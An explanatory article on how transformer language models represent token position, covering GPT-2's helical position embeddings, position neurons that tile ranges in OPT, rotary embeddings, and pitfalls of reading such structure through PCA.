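# How transformer language models encode token position: position neurons, helical embeddings and the question of tiling

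## What would it mean for a model to tile token position?

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. It receives the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Order matters to almost any prediction ("the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" use the same words), but the central operation of a transformer ignores order. The network therefore needs another source for each token's position, its index counted from the start of the input, and has to carry that information in the same vectors that carry the meaning of the words.

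Researchers have found two forms of position encoding in transformer language models. In GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, the vectors that represent positions lie along a helix. In the smallest model of Meta AI's OPT family, *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) found ten neurons that switch on over different ranges of positions and together cover every position. The helix looks like a gradually changing coordinate, and the ten neurons look like tiles. These could be rival accounts of how a model encodes position or two views of one mechanism, depending on details of how transformers work.

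### The parts of a transformer

For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that the model looks up in a table, and each layer adds its output to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers to read unless something removes it. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which processes each token separately.

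In attention, learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The token at position m compares its query qₘ with the key kₙ of the token at position n, and the comparison sets how much of the value vₙ it takes in. In the formula of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, the weight is

aₘₙ = exp(qₘ·kₙ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(qₘ·kⱼ / √d),

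where d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the output at m is the sum Σₙ aₘₙvₙ. Models of the GPT kind add a causal mask, which sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, so that each token draws only on itself and what came before.

An MLP neuron is a simpler object. It takes a weighted sum of its input x, adds a constant, and passes the result through a nonlinearity:

aᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

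The neuron is on when x lies far enough along the direction wᵢ, and the constant bᵢ sets the threshold. When it is on, it adds aᵢuᵢ to the residual stream, where uᵢ is a fixed output vector. The function max(0, ·) is called ReLU. *OPT* (2022) reports that all models in that family use it, which makes them convenient to study because a neuron's activity is either exactly zero or positive, so "on" needs no arbitrary cut-off. GPT-2 uses a smoother function of similar shape.

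Studying individual units makes more sense in the MLP than in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour, so its individual coordinates have no special status. Rotating the MLP's neurons would generally change the model's behaviour because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, and Voita and colleagues give this as their reason to expect meaningful features in single neurons. "This unit responds to positions 200 to 300" is therefore a stronger claim about an MLP neuron than about the 417th entry of the residual stream.

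### Where order comes from

The attention formula uses m and n only as labels, so shuffling the tokens along with their keys and values doesn't change the sum for a given query. The MLP doesn't distinguish positions either, since it applies the same weights at each one. Without a mask or an added position signal, a transformer therefore can't use the order of the tokens.

GPT-2 and OPT solve this with learned position embeddings. The model keeps a second table with one vector for each position, and before the first layer it adds the vector for position 300 to the embedding of whichever token is there. The smallest GPT-2 has 1,024 such vectors of 768 numbers each, while OPT has 2,048 positions. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (2022) describes how such models learn these vectors during pretraining. Nothing in the scheme encodes the fact that 300 is next to 301. Any order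 in the finished table comes from training, which is why a helix in it is worth explaining. The table also has a fixed length, and *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) shows OPT's performance falling sharply past the length it was trained on. Vaswani and colleagues used a fixed alternative, in which each entry of the position vector is a sine or cosine of the position, with wavelengths from 2π to 10,000·2π tokens. They also tried learned vectors and got nearly identical results.

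Rotary embeddings encode position by rotating queries and keys instead of adding a position vector. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to position, which is mθ for a query at position m and nθ for a key at position n. Rotating both by the same amount leaves their dot product unchanged, so the attention score depends on the two tokens' contents and on the distance m − n. Different pairs rotate at different speeds, from one radian per token down to roughly a ten-thousandth of that. A blog post by the trading firm Jane Street compares the rotations to the hands of a clock and calls the scheme the most popular one, and *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) also describes it as the most common strategy. Rotary models don't add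 absolute position directly to the residual stream, so a neuron that responds to position 300 has to get that information through attention.

Some models work well without a position scheme. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters without one and compared it with an otherwise equal model that had learned position embeddings. The perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, was 13.10 without the embeddings and 13.05 with them. They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict position from the model's vectors. There was no position information in the first layer, but there was a usable signal within four layers, and by the middle of the network there was about as much as in the model with learned embeddings. They repeated the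 experiment on a model without a causal mask, which fills in blanks using the tokens on both sides. Its perplexity was 147.18 without position information and 4.06 with it. Haviv and colleagues conjecture that the causal mask lets each token estimate how many tokens precede it.

To see how that can happen, suppose a first-layer attention head spreads its weight evenly over every token it can see, and the value vectors have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular, as random high-dimensional vectors are. The output at position n is then an average of n vectors, with length about 1/√n, and its cosine similarity to the output at an earlier position m is about √(m/n). So outputs get shorter along the text, and nearby outputs are more similar than distant ones (0.998 for positions 300 and 301, 0.71 for 300 and 600). *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language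 Models* (2023) points to the shrinking, and finds position information even in an untrained, randomly initialised model. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, point to the similarity. In small transformers, they measured how often the nearer of two earlier tokens had the vector more similar to the current token's. For most configurations, this rose from about 50% (chance) to over 80% after one layer, with or without training. In the trained models, vector length ordered the tokens less reliably than similarity did.

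The formula also implies that position gets harder to read as the text goes on. Positions 3 and 4 have a similarity of 0.87, compared with 0.9995 for positions 1,000 and 1,001. Consistent with this, Haviv and colleagues' probe was accurate near the start of the text and became less precise further in.

### Three ways to write down position 300

Take an input of 1,000 tokens and suppose that a network wants to mark the token at position 300.

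A model could represent position 300 of 1,000 as a single number, 0.3, along one direction in the residual stream. A neuron that reads this direction can separate early positions from late ones with one threshold, and subtracting two such numbers gives the distance between two tokens. But the neuron cannot respond only to middle positions, because if its weighted sum is above threshold at 300, it is also above threshold everywhere to one side of 300. Neighbouring positions also differ by only a thousandth of the range, so a little noise confuses them.

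The model could encode position as a point on a circle plus a height. If the angle goes round once every 250 positions while the height climbs from 0 to 1, the 1,000 positions form a helix of four turns. Position 300 has gone round once plus 72 degrees, so its code is (cos 72°, sin 72°, 0.3), or about (0.31, 0.95, 0.30). Neighbours are now about 25 times further apart than on the line, but the code needs two extra dimensions. Moving along by a fixed number of tokens is always the same rotation and change in height, which suits a network that often has to look back one or two tokens. Vaswani and colleagues chose sinusoids for a similar reason. However, positions 50, 300, 550 and 800 share an angle, so only the height separates them. A single neuron still cannot isolate position 300, because its code is exactly halfway between the codes for 50 and 550, and a weighted sum that is above threshold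 at the midpoint must also be above it at one or both ends.

Or it could use ten units that each cover 100 positions. Position 300 falls in the third block, so the code is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The third unit alone now isolates the third hundred, and a later layer can attach any effect to any block by giving each unit its own weight. This code uses ten units in place of one or three directions, and it is coarse, since positions 299 and 300 have the same code while the codes for 300 and 301 differ as much as those for 1 and 1,000. Overlapping the blocks gives finer resolution, but ten units with one range each have at most 20 edges, which cut the input into at most 21 distinguishable stretches. A unit that switches on and off several times has more edges, so it can separate more stretches. An MLP neuron that does this is called an oscillatory neuron.

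A tuning curve plots a unit's mean activity, or how often it fires, against position. The tuning curves of the helix's three coordinates are two waves and a ramp, while those of the block code are ten boxes. Units tile position when each responds to a limited part of the range and together they cover all of it. In a smooth code, position can be read from a few directions along which activity changes gradually, as on the line and the helix. The averages computed under a causal mask also change gradually, though nobody designed them as a code.

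The idea of tiling comes from neuroscience. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported neurons in the rat hippocampus that fire when the animal is in one part of its enclosure and stay mostly silent elsewhere. These neurons, now called place cells, prefer different spots, which overlap and together cover the enclosure, so an experimenter can estimate where the rat is from which cells are firing. Grid cells, in a neighbouring brain region, fire at many regularly spaced spots and look more like oscillatory neurons. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a language model counts, cites work on both. The comparison concerns the shape of the tuning curves and isn't evidence that brains and transformers develop them in the same way.

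### How to tell the codes apart

A model can have both codes at once, so finding one does not rule out the other. Take a neuron that reads the four-turn helix with weights (cos 72°, sin 72°, 0) and a threshold of 0.9. It is on from about position 283 to 317, and again around 50, 550 and 800. Its tuning curve has separate bumps even though its input is a smooth curve. Conversely, if ten units have broad, overlapping, bell-shaped tuning curves instead of boxes, the list of their ten activities changes gradually with position and so traces a smooth curve.

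The tuning curves of MLP neurons can help distinguish tiling from a smooth code. Under tiling, each curve should be near zero over most of the range and high in a limited part, whereas a purely smooth code should produce ramps and slow waves. The neurons must also cover the whole range between them, so fifty position neurons that all respond to the first few tokens are not a tiling. Coverage without gaps is weak evidence by itself, since a search through thousands of neurons may well find some set that covers everything. It is stronger evidence if the neurons' ranges are similar in width and evenly shifted, and no neuron is redundant.

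The number of dimensions also helps distinguish tiling from a helix, and researchers usually measure it with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA subtracts the mean from a set of vectors, then finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Three components capture all of the helix's variation. The ten boxes require nine, each capturing a ninth, so the top three capture only a third. Broad bumps fall in between. But PCA turns a row of evenly shifted bumps into components that look roughly like waves, so waves in a PCA plot do not show that the underlying units are wave-shaped.

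A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has the opposite bias. This separate network learns to rebuild a model's activation vector x as a sum, x ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ, from a dictionary of directions dᵢ that usually has many more entries than x has numbers. Training penalises both errors and active entries, so only a few of the fᵢ are above zero for any one token. Each entry, with its activation fᵢ and direction dᵢ, is called an SAE feature, or latent. The penalty on active entries may lead the SAE to cut a smooth curve into short pieces and assign a feature to each, so tiles among SAE features could come from either the model or the SAE.

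The most direct test is to remove one unit. Silencing the third of the ten boxes should do harm only at positions 201 to 300. Deleting the height from the helix should do harm throughout, because every position could then be confused with its counterparts on the other turns. To show which code the model uses, the test has to measure the effect on the model's predictions, because a newly trained probe could miss the harm. With the third box silent, positions 201 to 300 all produce a row of ten zeros, which no other position produces, so the probe could still recognise them. The model's later layers could not adapt in that way, because their weights were trained on a 1 in the third place.

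## What shape do learned position embeddings have?

The table of position embeddings is the only part of GPT-2 that represents position by itself, before the model adds it to the token embeddings. In the smallest GPT-2, the table has one row for each position from 0 to 1,023. Adam Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, applied PCA to these rows and found that three directions account for about 90% of their variance. Plotted along those directions, the rows form a helix that runs from the earliest positions to the latest.

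The low dimension was unsurprising. Yedidia points out that an engineer could store the position in a single entry of the vector and leave the other 767 for the token's meaning. The curl was unexpected, and Yedidia offers no firm explanation for it.

The remaining 10% isn't negligible. Because variance is a squared quantity, the rows typically stray from the helix's three directions by about a third as much as they spread within them (√(0.1/0.9) ≈ 0.33). That is much larger than the step from one position to the next, which is only 2.5% of the radius on the four-turn helix of the earlier example. The remainder could therefore help the model tell neighbouring positions apart, or it could be mostly noise, and PCA cannot show which. One commenter on the post warned that a model with only three numbers for position might perform worse.

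### Nine GPT-2 models

Yedidia repeated the analysis on all nine GPT-2 models in TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting language models. OpenAI trained four of them and Stanford the other five. Eight show a clear helix, but the shape is much less distinct in GPT-2 XL, the largest of OpenAI's four. Because the models were trained separately, this is good evidence that the helix isn't an accident of one training run. The helices in the Stanford models are shakier, make more loops, and have less of their variance in three directions. The only difference in training that Yedidia knows of is the text, and Yedidia doesn't claim that this is the cause.

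*Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* describes another helix. The model has no MLPs, so a model can evidently learn this shape without MLP neurons to read it.

In the OpenAI models, the early end of the helix looks frayed. When Yedidia left out the first 100 positions, the fraying disappeared and the top three directions explained substantially more of the variance, while the Stanford models hardly changed. A separate PCA of the first 100 positions shows that the first few are far apart in the OpenAI models. The early positions seem to use some directions that later ones don't, and these are hard to see in a plot of the whole table. A neuron that responds only to the first few tokens may be responding to those directions rather than to the helix.

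Positions 0 and 1,023 are outliers. Yedidia omitted position 0 from the plots and had no explanation for position 1,023. The two-layer model has the same two exceptions, and its vector for position 1,023 lies close to the origin in a plot of the first two components. The author guesses that this vector matters less because the last token never has to attend to a later one. A more specific reason may be that the causal mask stops every other token from attending to the last one, so its embedding affects only the prediction at position 1,023 itself. If training uses blocks of 1,024 tokens and the next token lies outside the block, there is no prediction to score, and nothing pushes the embedding away from its small random starting values.

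Position 0 may be an outlier for a different reason. In *Learned Transformer Position Embeddings Have a Low-Dimensional Structure*, Wennberg and Henter (2024) found outliers at both ends of the table in ALBERT, a compact relative of Google's BERT. Every ALBERT input starts with the same marker and ends with another, and the model only uses the sum of a marker's vector and its position vector. Adding any vector to one and subtracting it from the other leaves the sum unchanged, so the position vector on its own is largely arbitrary. Something similar may happen in GPT-2, whose inputs generally start with an end-of-text marker, although that marker can also occur later in a text. Another possible cause is that position 0 is the only position with nothing before it to attend to.

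### Waves in the columns, stripes in the similarities

People had noticed parts of this structure before anyone plotted the helix. Yedidia mentions a Reddit post which observed that many single entries of the position vectors, followed from one position to the next, trace something like a sine wave. Lukas Finnevden had found that the cosine similarity between rows rises and falls periodically. Both observations follow from the helix, which one can write as

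p(n) = c + r cos(ωn) a + r sin(ωn) b + hn e.

Here a, b and e are perpendicular directions of length 1, c is a constant vector, r is the radius, ω is the angle per token and h is the climb per token. Entry j of the vector is then

pⱼ(n) = cⱼ + r(aⱼ cos ωn + bⱼ sin ωn) + h eⱼ n.

The cosine and sine in brackets have the same frequency, so they add up to a single wave. Each entry is therefore a wave along a sloping line. The waves all have the same wavelength but differ in size and starting point.

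For the similarity between rows, leave out c and multiply two positions together:

p(m)·p(n) = r² cos(ω(m − n)) + h²mn.

The first term depends only on the distance between the positions and repeats at every turn. On the same four-turn helix, the cosine similarity between position 300 and position 425, half a turn away, is −0.77. It rises to 0.98 at position 550, one full turn away, and is 0.93 at position 800, two full turns away. This repetition appears as diagonal stripes on a heat map of all pairs of positions.

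In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) reached a similar description of GPT-2 using only the model's weights. They identified a linear component in the position embeddings, which corresponds to the height of the helix, and a sinusoidal component, which corresponds to its circle.

Stripes alone don't show that the embeddings form a helix. *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* (Wang and Chen, 2020), a peer-reviewed comparison of several models, found periodic similarity both in GPT-2 and in the fixed sinusoids of Vaswani and colleagues, which combine many wavelengths and don't fit in three dimensions. *Giving LLMs too much RoPE* (Luo and Love, 2025) reports strong oscillations in GPT-2 at every size, including GPT-2 XL, where Yedidia saw no clear helix. The XL embeddings may follow a curve that turns in several planes at once,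 which could produce strong oscillations without a clear helix.

### Position and token embeddings barely overlap

In GPT-2, token embeddings and position embeddings barely overlap, which should help later layers recover both from their sum. Yedidia answered a reader's question about this with a scatter plot for GPT-2 small, in which the token embeddings avoid the three directions of the helix. *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* (Gibson, 2025) gives 0.15 as the largest cosine similarity between a token embedding and a position embedding. That maximum comes from a glitch token, an odd string that models tend to handle badly.

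That maximum is less impressive than it sounds, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are already nearly orthogonal. Two random vectors of 768 numbers typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, positive or negative. GPT-2 small has about 51 million pairs of a token and a position, and among that many random pairs the largest similarity would be around 0.2. The scatter plot is better evidence that training has kept token and position embeddings separate.

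The position vectors also leave many entries nearly unused. *positional encoding visualization* (2022) estimates that BERT's position vectors use around 40 entries and that GPT-2's use more, but warns that these counts depend on the plot's settings. If the token embeddings vary mostly in the other entries, adding the two vectors is nearly equivalent to concatenating them.

Near-orthogonality also limits a side effect of layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each attention part and each MLP. Because layer normalisation rescales the sum of the token embedding e and the position embedding p, the length of p affects how strongly the word comes through. If e and p are perpendicular, their sum has length √(|e|² + |p|²). Gibson finds that |p| varies only moderately after the first 100 positions in GPT-2 small, medium and large, so normalisation scales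 a word by nearly the same amount at position 300 as at position 900. The first position is different, and Kamoda and colleagues attribute the first token's high attention scores to layer normalisation.

Attention can still mix token and position information when their embeddings are perpendicular. Kamoda and colleagues split GPT-2's first-layer attention scores into six terms. Two of these combine a token embedding e with a position embedding p through a learned matrix W, in products of the form e·W·p, which can be large even when e·p is zero.

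### Tables that turn in several planes

Not every model that learns its position embeddings has a low-dimensional table like GPT-2's. Wang and Chen compared GPT-2 with BERT and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with a revised training procedure. They fitted a linear formula that predicts the position from the vector, using four-fifths of the first 512 positions, and tested it on the rest. The formula missed by an average of 1.0 position for GPT-2, 6.1 for RoBERTa and 34.1 for BERT, compared with about 128 for always guessing the middle position. They also fitted a classifier that judges which of two positions comes first, and it was wrong 1.6% of the time for GPT-2, 7.2% for RoBERTa and 19.7% for BERT.

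In the linear test, the formula was fitted to only about 410 vectors of 768 numbers each, so it could match them exactly whatever the table looked like. It could succeed on the other positions only if their vectors were predictable from the rest of the table. The small error for GPT-2 is therefore evidence of smoothness as much as of a straight coordinate.

On the heat maps, BERT's rows resemble their near neighbours and show no pattern at longer range. The map also has a visible break at position 128, because BERT was trained first on inputs of 128 tokens and later on inputs of 512. Wang and Chen think the training task explains most of the contrast with GPT-2, since a model given the words on both sides of a blank can often fill it from nearby words, without precise positions. They also used each table as the starting point for a small text classifier. GPT-2's table raised average accuracy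 over six tasks only slightly, to 79.7%, compared with 78.7% for BERT's and 78.0% for random vectors.

Wennberg and Henter ran PCA on the position embeddings of twelve versions of BERT and ALBERT. The top three components hold 23% to 28% of the variance in BERT and 27% to 50% in ALBERT, far below the 90% in GPT-2. The tables are still low-dimensional. Ten components hold 53% to 65% of the variance in BERT and 68% to nearly 100% in ALBERT, compared with 10% to 23% for the same models' word embeddings. In the ALBERT tables they plot, the components are waves that come in pairs, like a sine and a cosine. In one of these tables, the main waves complete 1, 5, 15 and 49 cycles over the 512 positions. So ALBERT's curve turns in several planes at different speeds, whereas GPT-2's turns mostly in one.

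A heat map can fail to show waves when several lengths are mixed. The waves all peak at distance zero, but further away their peaks fall in different places, so their sum can look like a single hump along the diagonal. This may explain why *Absolute Position Embedding Learns Sinusoid-like Waves for Attention Based on Relative Position* (Yamamoto and Matsuzaki, 2023) found waves in RoBERTa and other models that learn by filling in blanks, where Wang and Chen saw no periodic pattern. PCA can produce waves from units that aren't wave-shaped, so the share of variance in the first few components is more informative than the waves themselves.

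That share can vary greatly with the model's design. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) compares two versions of a BERT-like model. In the version with ordinary learned position embeddings, the first two components hold only 23.4% of the embeddings' variance and consist mainly of fast waves. In the version that keeps position in a separate 48-number vector, two slow waves hold 94.1%. Sharing a space with the words may complicate the shape, although GPT-2 learned a simple one under the same constraint.

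### Galactica, OPT and retrained GPT-2s

All the models in Luo and Love's comparison use learned position embeddings and predict the next token. Meta trained Galactica on academic papers. CodeParrot uses the GPT-2 architecture and was trained on Python code.

| Family | Sizes with periodic similarity | Other sizes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | all | – |
| Galactica | 125M, 1.3B | 6.7B: closer to a steady decline |
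| OPT | 350M, much like GPT-2 | 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B, 6.7B: no periodic structure |
| CodeParrot | 110M, with a pattern unlike GPT-2's | 1.5B: differs further, from GPT-2 of the same size too |

Size alone can't account for this, because OPT lacks the pattern both below and above 350 million parameters. Architecture alone can't either, because copies of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on neuroscience articles lack the oscillations of OpenAI's model. Luo and Love examined copies trained with the text in forward, backward or shuffled order. In all three cases, similarity declines weakly over about 450 tokens, dips below zero and then returns to zero. The comparison comes from a blog post that judges periodicity from plots without measuring it numerically, so borderline cases such as Galactica-6.7B could be classified either way.

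In *What do learned positional embeddings look like?*, Halvdansson (2025) trained an 89-million-parameter model for two passes through a collection of simple stories. The model's 256 position vectors vary continuously with position, but they are noisy and do not resemble sinusoids. Two passes may be too few for a cleaner shape to form.

A position embedding table can be smooth without being periodic. Halvdansson notes that the squared distance between unit vectors u and v is 2(1 − u·v). Nearby positions therefore have nearby vectors if similarity falls slowly from 1, whether or not it rises again further out. The vectors could lie along a gentle arc, for example. So OPT-125M's position embeddings could still form a smooth curve, but the missing stripes mean that it doesn't keep turning back on itself as GPT-2's does.

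OPT-125M is also the model in which Voita and colleagues found ten neurons that together cover every position. Those neurons are the best-known set of tiles, but the best-known helix is in GPT-2, so we can't assume that the ten neurons read a similar helix.

### Rotary models have no such table

In the discussion of Yedidia's post, a reader shared graphs in which three dimensions captured almost all of GPT-2's position embeddings, while Mistral 7B and Pythia 14M seemed to use every dimension. Another reader objected that Mistral and Pythia use rotary embeddings and have no position embedding matrix. The first reader conceded that the graphs probably showed the rotary values.

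Those values are sines and cosines of the rotation angles, and in the standard scheme a formula sets them before training starts. Two models with the same rotary settings have the same values, even if one is untrained, so a plot of the values can't show what a model has learned. The values also spread over many dimensions, which is unsurprising because there are many rotation speeds.

Looking for a learned position curve in a rotary model requires averaging the residual stream at each position over many texts. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, did this for the middle layers of GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B, a rotary model. GPT-2 shows a clear pattern in every pairing of the first six components, which suggests that its position curve isn't confined to three dimensions. (They call the model GPT-2 Large but say it has 12 blocks,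 the depth of GPT-2 small, so it is unclear which one the plots show.) In LLaMA, the early positions form a long tail that leads into a dense cloud of later ones, and the pattern disappears after the first few components. Ning and colleagues could not tell whether the tail comes from the rotary embeddings, from attention outputs growing more alike as more tokens precede them, or from both.

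## Why is the position curve smooth, and does it last through the layers?

GPT-2's position table shows only what enters the first layer. Further in, position shares the residual stream with the words and with everything the layers have written there. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in transformers via disentangling position and context*, separated the two by averaging. They ran many texts through a model and, at each layer, wrote the vector of text c at position t as

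h(c,t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c,t).

Here μ is the mean over all texts and positions. The vector pos(t) is the mean over all texts at position t, minus μ, and ctx(c) is the mean over all positions in text c, minus μ. The remainder is resid(c,t). The vectors pos(t) are called the positional basis, though they are often linearly dependent and so not strictly a basis.

The remainder contains any effect of position that differs between texts, while the positional basis keeps only the average effect. Suppose one entry of the vector is 1 and then 3 at two positions in one text, and 5 and then 9 at the same positions in another. The overall mean is 4.5. Relative to that mean, the position means are −1.5 and +1.5, and the context means are −2.5 and +2.5. These add up to 0.5 and 3.5 for the first text and 5.5 and 8.5 for the second, so the remainders are all plus or minus 0.5. They arise because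 the entry climbs more steeply in the second text than in the first.

### The curve from layer to layer

Song and Zhong found that in most layers pos(t) moves along a smooth, low-dimensional curve, often a spiral. They estimate its rank, the number of directions that stand out from noise, at about 11 in GPT-2 and 9 in Llama 2, a rotary model from Meta. This is consistent with three directions holding 90% of the variance in GPT-2's table, because rank also counts directions that hold little of the variance.

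The two models differ much more in how large the curve is. The norm of the position part relative to the whole is 0.84 in GPT-2 but only 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2. This fits their designs, since only GPT-2 adds a position vector to the residual stream. The smaller signal can still be useful, because a later layer can amplify it with large weights.

The position means are also nearly orthogonal to the context means, so a separation like the one between GPT-2's position and token tables also exists deeper in the network. Song and Zhong got much the same curve when they fed the models random tokens, so it can't be a by-product of how real documents are laid out, such as having titles near the start. The curve collapses in the last layers, plausibly because those layers prepare the prediction of the next token, which seldom depends on whether the token is number 300 or 600.

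Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, used the same averaging to track how the curve forms in models that have no position table. They continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 50 billion tokens in several versions, including one with rotary embeddings, one with no position scheme, and one with ALiBi, which lowers each attention score by a penalty proportional to distance. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had distinctive position means, and the rest were nearly alike. By the seventh layer, the means were spread out evenly over all positions.

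Position information seems to travel forward from those first tokens. In versions where each token could attend only to the last 512 tokens, the number of distinct position means grew by about 512 with each layer, which is as fast as information can move through such a window. Dong and colleagues also deleted the positional basis of the first four tokens inside attention. In the version without a position scheme, the later position means no longer resembled the originals (a cosine similarity of −0.18), and perplexity rose from 7.56 to over 1,000. Deleting the basis for tokens 4 to 256 left a similarity of 0.90 and a perplexity of 10.23.

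The perplexity figures are hard to interpret, however. Models tend to attend heavily to the first tokens whatever they contain, so altering them can raise perplexity for reasons unrelated to position. In the rotary version, deleting the basis of the first four tokens again pushed perplexity above 1,000, but deleting their whole position vector, the basis plus the overall mean, raised it only from 6.06 to 12.28. If the loss of position were the only cause, deleting the whole vector should have raised perplexity at least as much as deleting the basis alone.

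Another of their experiments tests whether the model can use points between learned positions. In the version without a position scheme, they replaced the position means in the fourth layer with a set interpolated so that the curve for 2,048 tokens covered about twice as many. They left the first four tokens alone and enlarged the new vectors by a tenth. On 4,096 tokens of book text, perplexity was 15.58, compared with more than 1,000 without the change. At the original length, the change raised perplexity from 11.92 to 13.54. So points that the model had not been trained on worked tolerably well as positions, as one would expect if later layers respond gradually to movement along the curve.

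### Low dimension follows from smoothness

Song and Zhong prove a theorem about the table of dot products pos(t)·pos(s). If its entries change gradually from one position to the next, a few slow waves reproduce the table closely, and the table is close to one of low rank. The smoother the table, the fewer waves it takes. Low rank and slow waves both follow from the similarity of neighbouring positions, so they are not independent findings about the position curve. The theorem assumes this similarity and does not explain why training produces it.

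Even a very irregular path can look low-dimensional under PCA. One example is a random walk in thousands of dimensions that takes each step in a new random direction. *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (2017), a study of influenza evolution, shows that the first principal component of such a walk holds at least 6/π² of the variance, or about 60%, even with infinitely many dimensions. Later components' shares fall off as 1/k², so the first three together hold about 83%. GPT-2's 90% is not much higher.

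PCA of a random walk also produces waves. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) derives that the walk's position along the k-th component at step t is proportional to cos(πkt/n), where n is the number of steps. Plotting one component against another therefore gives a looping figure called a Lissajous curve. In neuroscience, Dyer and Kording's *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (2023) discusses Shinn's demonstration that smooth or shifted signals yield oscillating components even when the signals themselves don't oscillate. A study of how transformers change during training, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), gives the same warning about its own plots and relies on their trend only because a separate measure of error agreed with it.

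The periodicity in GPT-2's position table does not depend on PCA, because the cosine similarities between the table's rows also rise and fall. In a random walk with unit steps, the average dot product of two points is the number of steps they share, which does not oscillate. A spiral in a PCA plot of a deeper layer is weaker evidence of periodicity unless the similarities there oscillate too.

### How a helix lets a head look back

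A proposal in the comments on *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* links the shape to attention heads that look back a fixed number of tokens. Many patterns in text depend on what came one or two tokens earlier, regardless of where in the text they occur. A head that looks back k tokens must do the same thing at every position, although the embedding table gives each position its own vector.

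On a helix it can. Measured along the helix's own axes, the formula for GPT-2's table becomes

p(t) = (r cos ωt, r sin ωt, ct),

with c now standing for the climb per token. Then

p(t − k) = R p(t) − (0, 0, ck),

where R rotates the first two coordinates by −ωk. Neither the rotation nor the translation depends on t, so one learned matrix and one learned constant serve all positions.

The dot product p(t)·p(s) has two terms. The first, r² cos ω(t − s), depends only on the distance between the two positions, while the second, c²ts, also depends on where the pair is in the text. The second term interferes with a head that attends by distance alone, but the head can remove it by leaving out the height. If its query matrix applies R to the circle and its key matrix copies the circle unchanged, the score is r² cos ω(t − k − s), which is highest at s = t − k.

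The attention score is just as large one full turn earlier, which on the four-turn helix means 250 tokens further back. A constant in the query can break this tie by multiplying the key's height on the helix, which adds a small bonus for later tokens and so favours the nearest candidate. Kamoda and colleagues compare the linear component they found in GPT-2 to ALiBi.

A straight line, p(t) = (0, 0, ct), permits the same shift, with a translation and no rotation. One commenter described a line as a helix that doesn't curve. But attention compares positions by dot products, and with a line, each query is a linear function of t and each key is a linear function of s. For a fixed t, the score is therefore linear in s and highest at one end. The head can attend most to the latest or earliest token but not to the one three places back, because a peak in the middle requires a curve.

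The shift argument explains why the curve would be a helix. Jane Street's post looks for every linear, continuous way to transform queries and keys so that only relative position matters. Moving by 2 tokens and then by 3 has to equal moving by 5, which leaves exponential growth or decay, rotation, and polynomial growth. If shifts must also preserve the distances between points of the curve, only rotation and steady drift, the simplest kind of polynomial growth, remain. Together they produce helices that turn in one or more planes, with the circle and the line as special cases. The post doesn't discuss learned tables, so applying its result to them is an analogy, and it holds only if training favours a uniform shift.

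A single slow wave is poorly suited to looking back an exact number of tokens. If the wave repeats every 250 tokens, the score one position from the peak is only 0.03% lower than at the peak. To give each neighbour about a third of the target's weight, the wave in the scores would need a height of roughly 3,200. A wave like the fastest one in the ALBERT table, with 49 cycles over 512 positions, would need a height of less than 6. The main helix in GPT-2 is therefore better suited to broad preferences for nearby text than to picking out the previous token. To pick out that token, a head probably needs either the faster, smaller components outside the three main directions or very large weights.

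### Norm and layer normalisation

The usual explanation for the curl is that it keeps the vectors short. Suppose a model has to keep neighbouring positions a certain distance, or step, apart to distinguish them. If 1,000 positions lie on a straight line centred on the origin, the furthest are 500 steps away from it. On the four-turn helix, also centred on the origin, no position is more than about 45 steps away, and all are at nearly the same distance. If training penalises large weights, as another commenter suggested, even a weak penalty would favour the helix.

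Layer normalisation is a second reason to avoid a long line. If a token embedding has length 1 and a position coordinate at right angles to it grows from 0 to 5, normalisation shrinks the token embedding at the last position to 1/√26, about a fifth of its original length. It also squeezes late positions together. After normalisation, the first fifth of the line runs from 0 to 0.71, while the last fifth runs only from 0.97 to 0.98. If the positions lie on a circle around the origin instead, normalisation scales them all by the same factor, so the token embedding has the same length at every position and equal steps stay equal.

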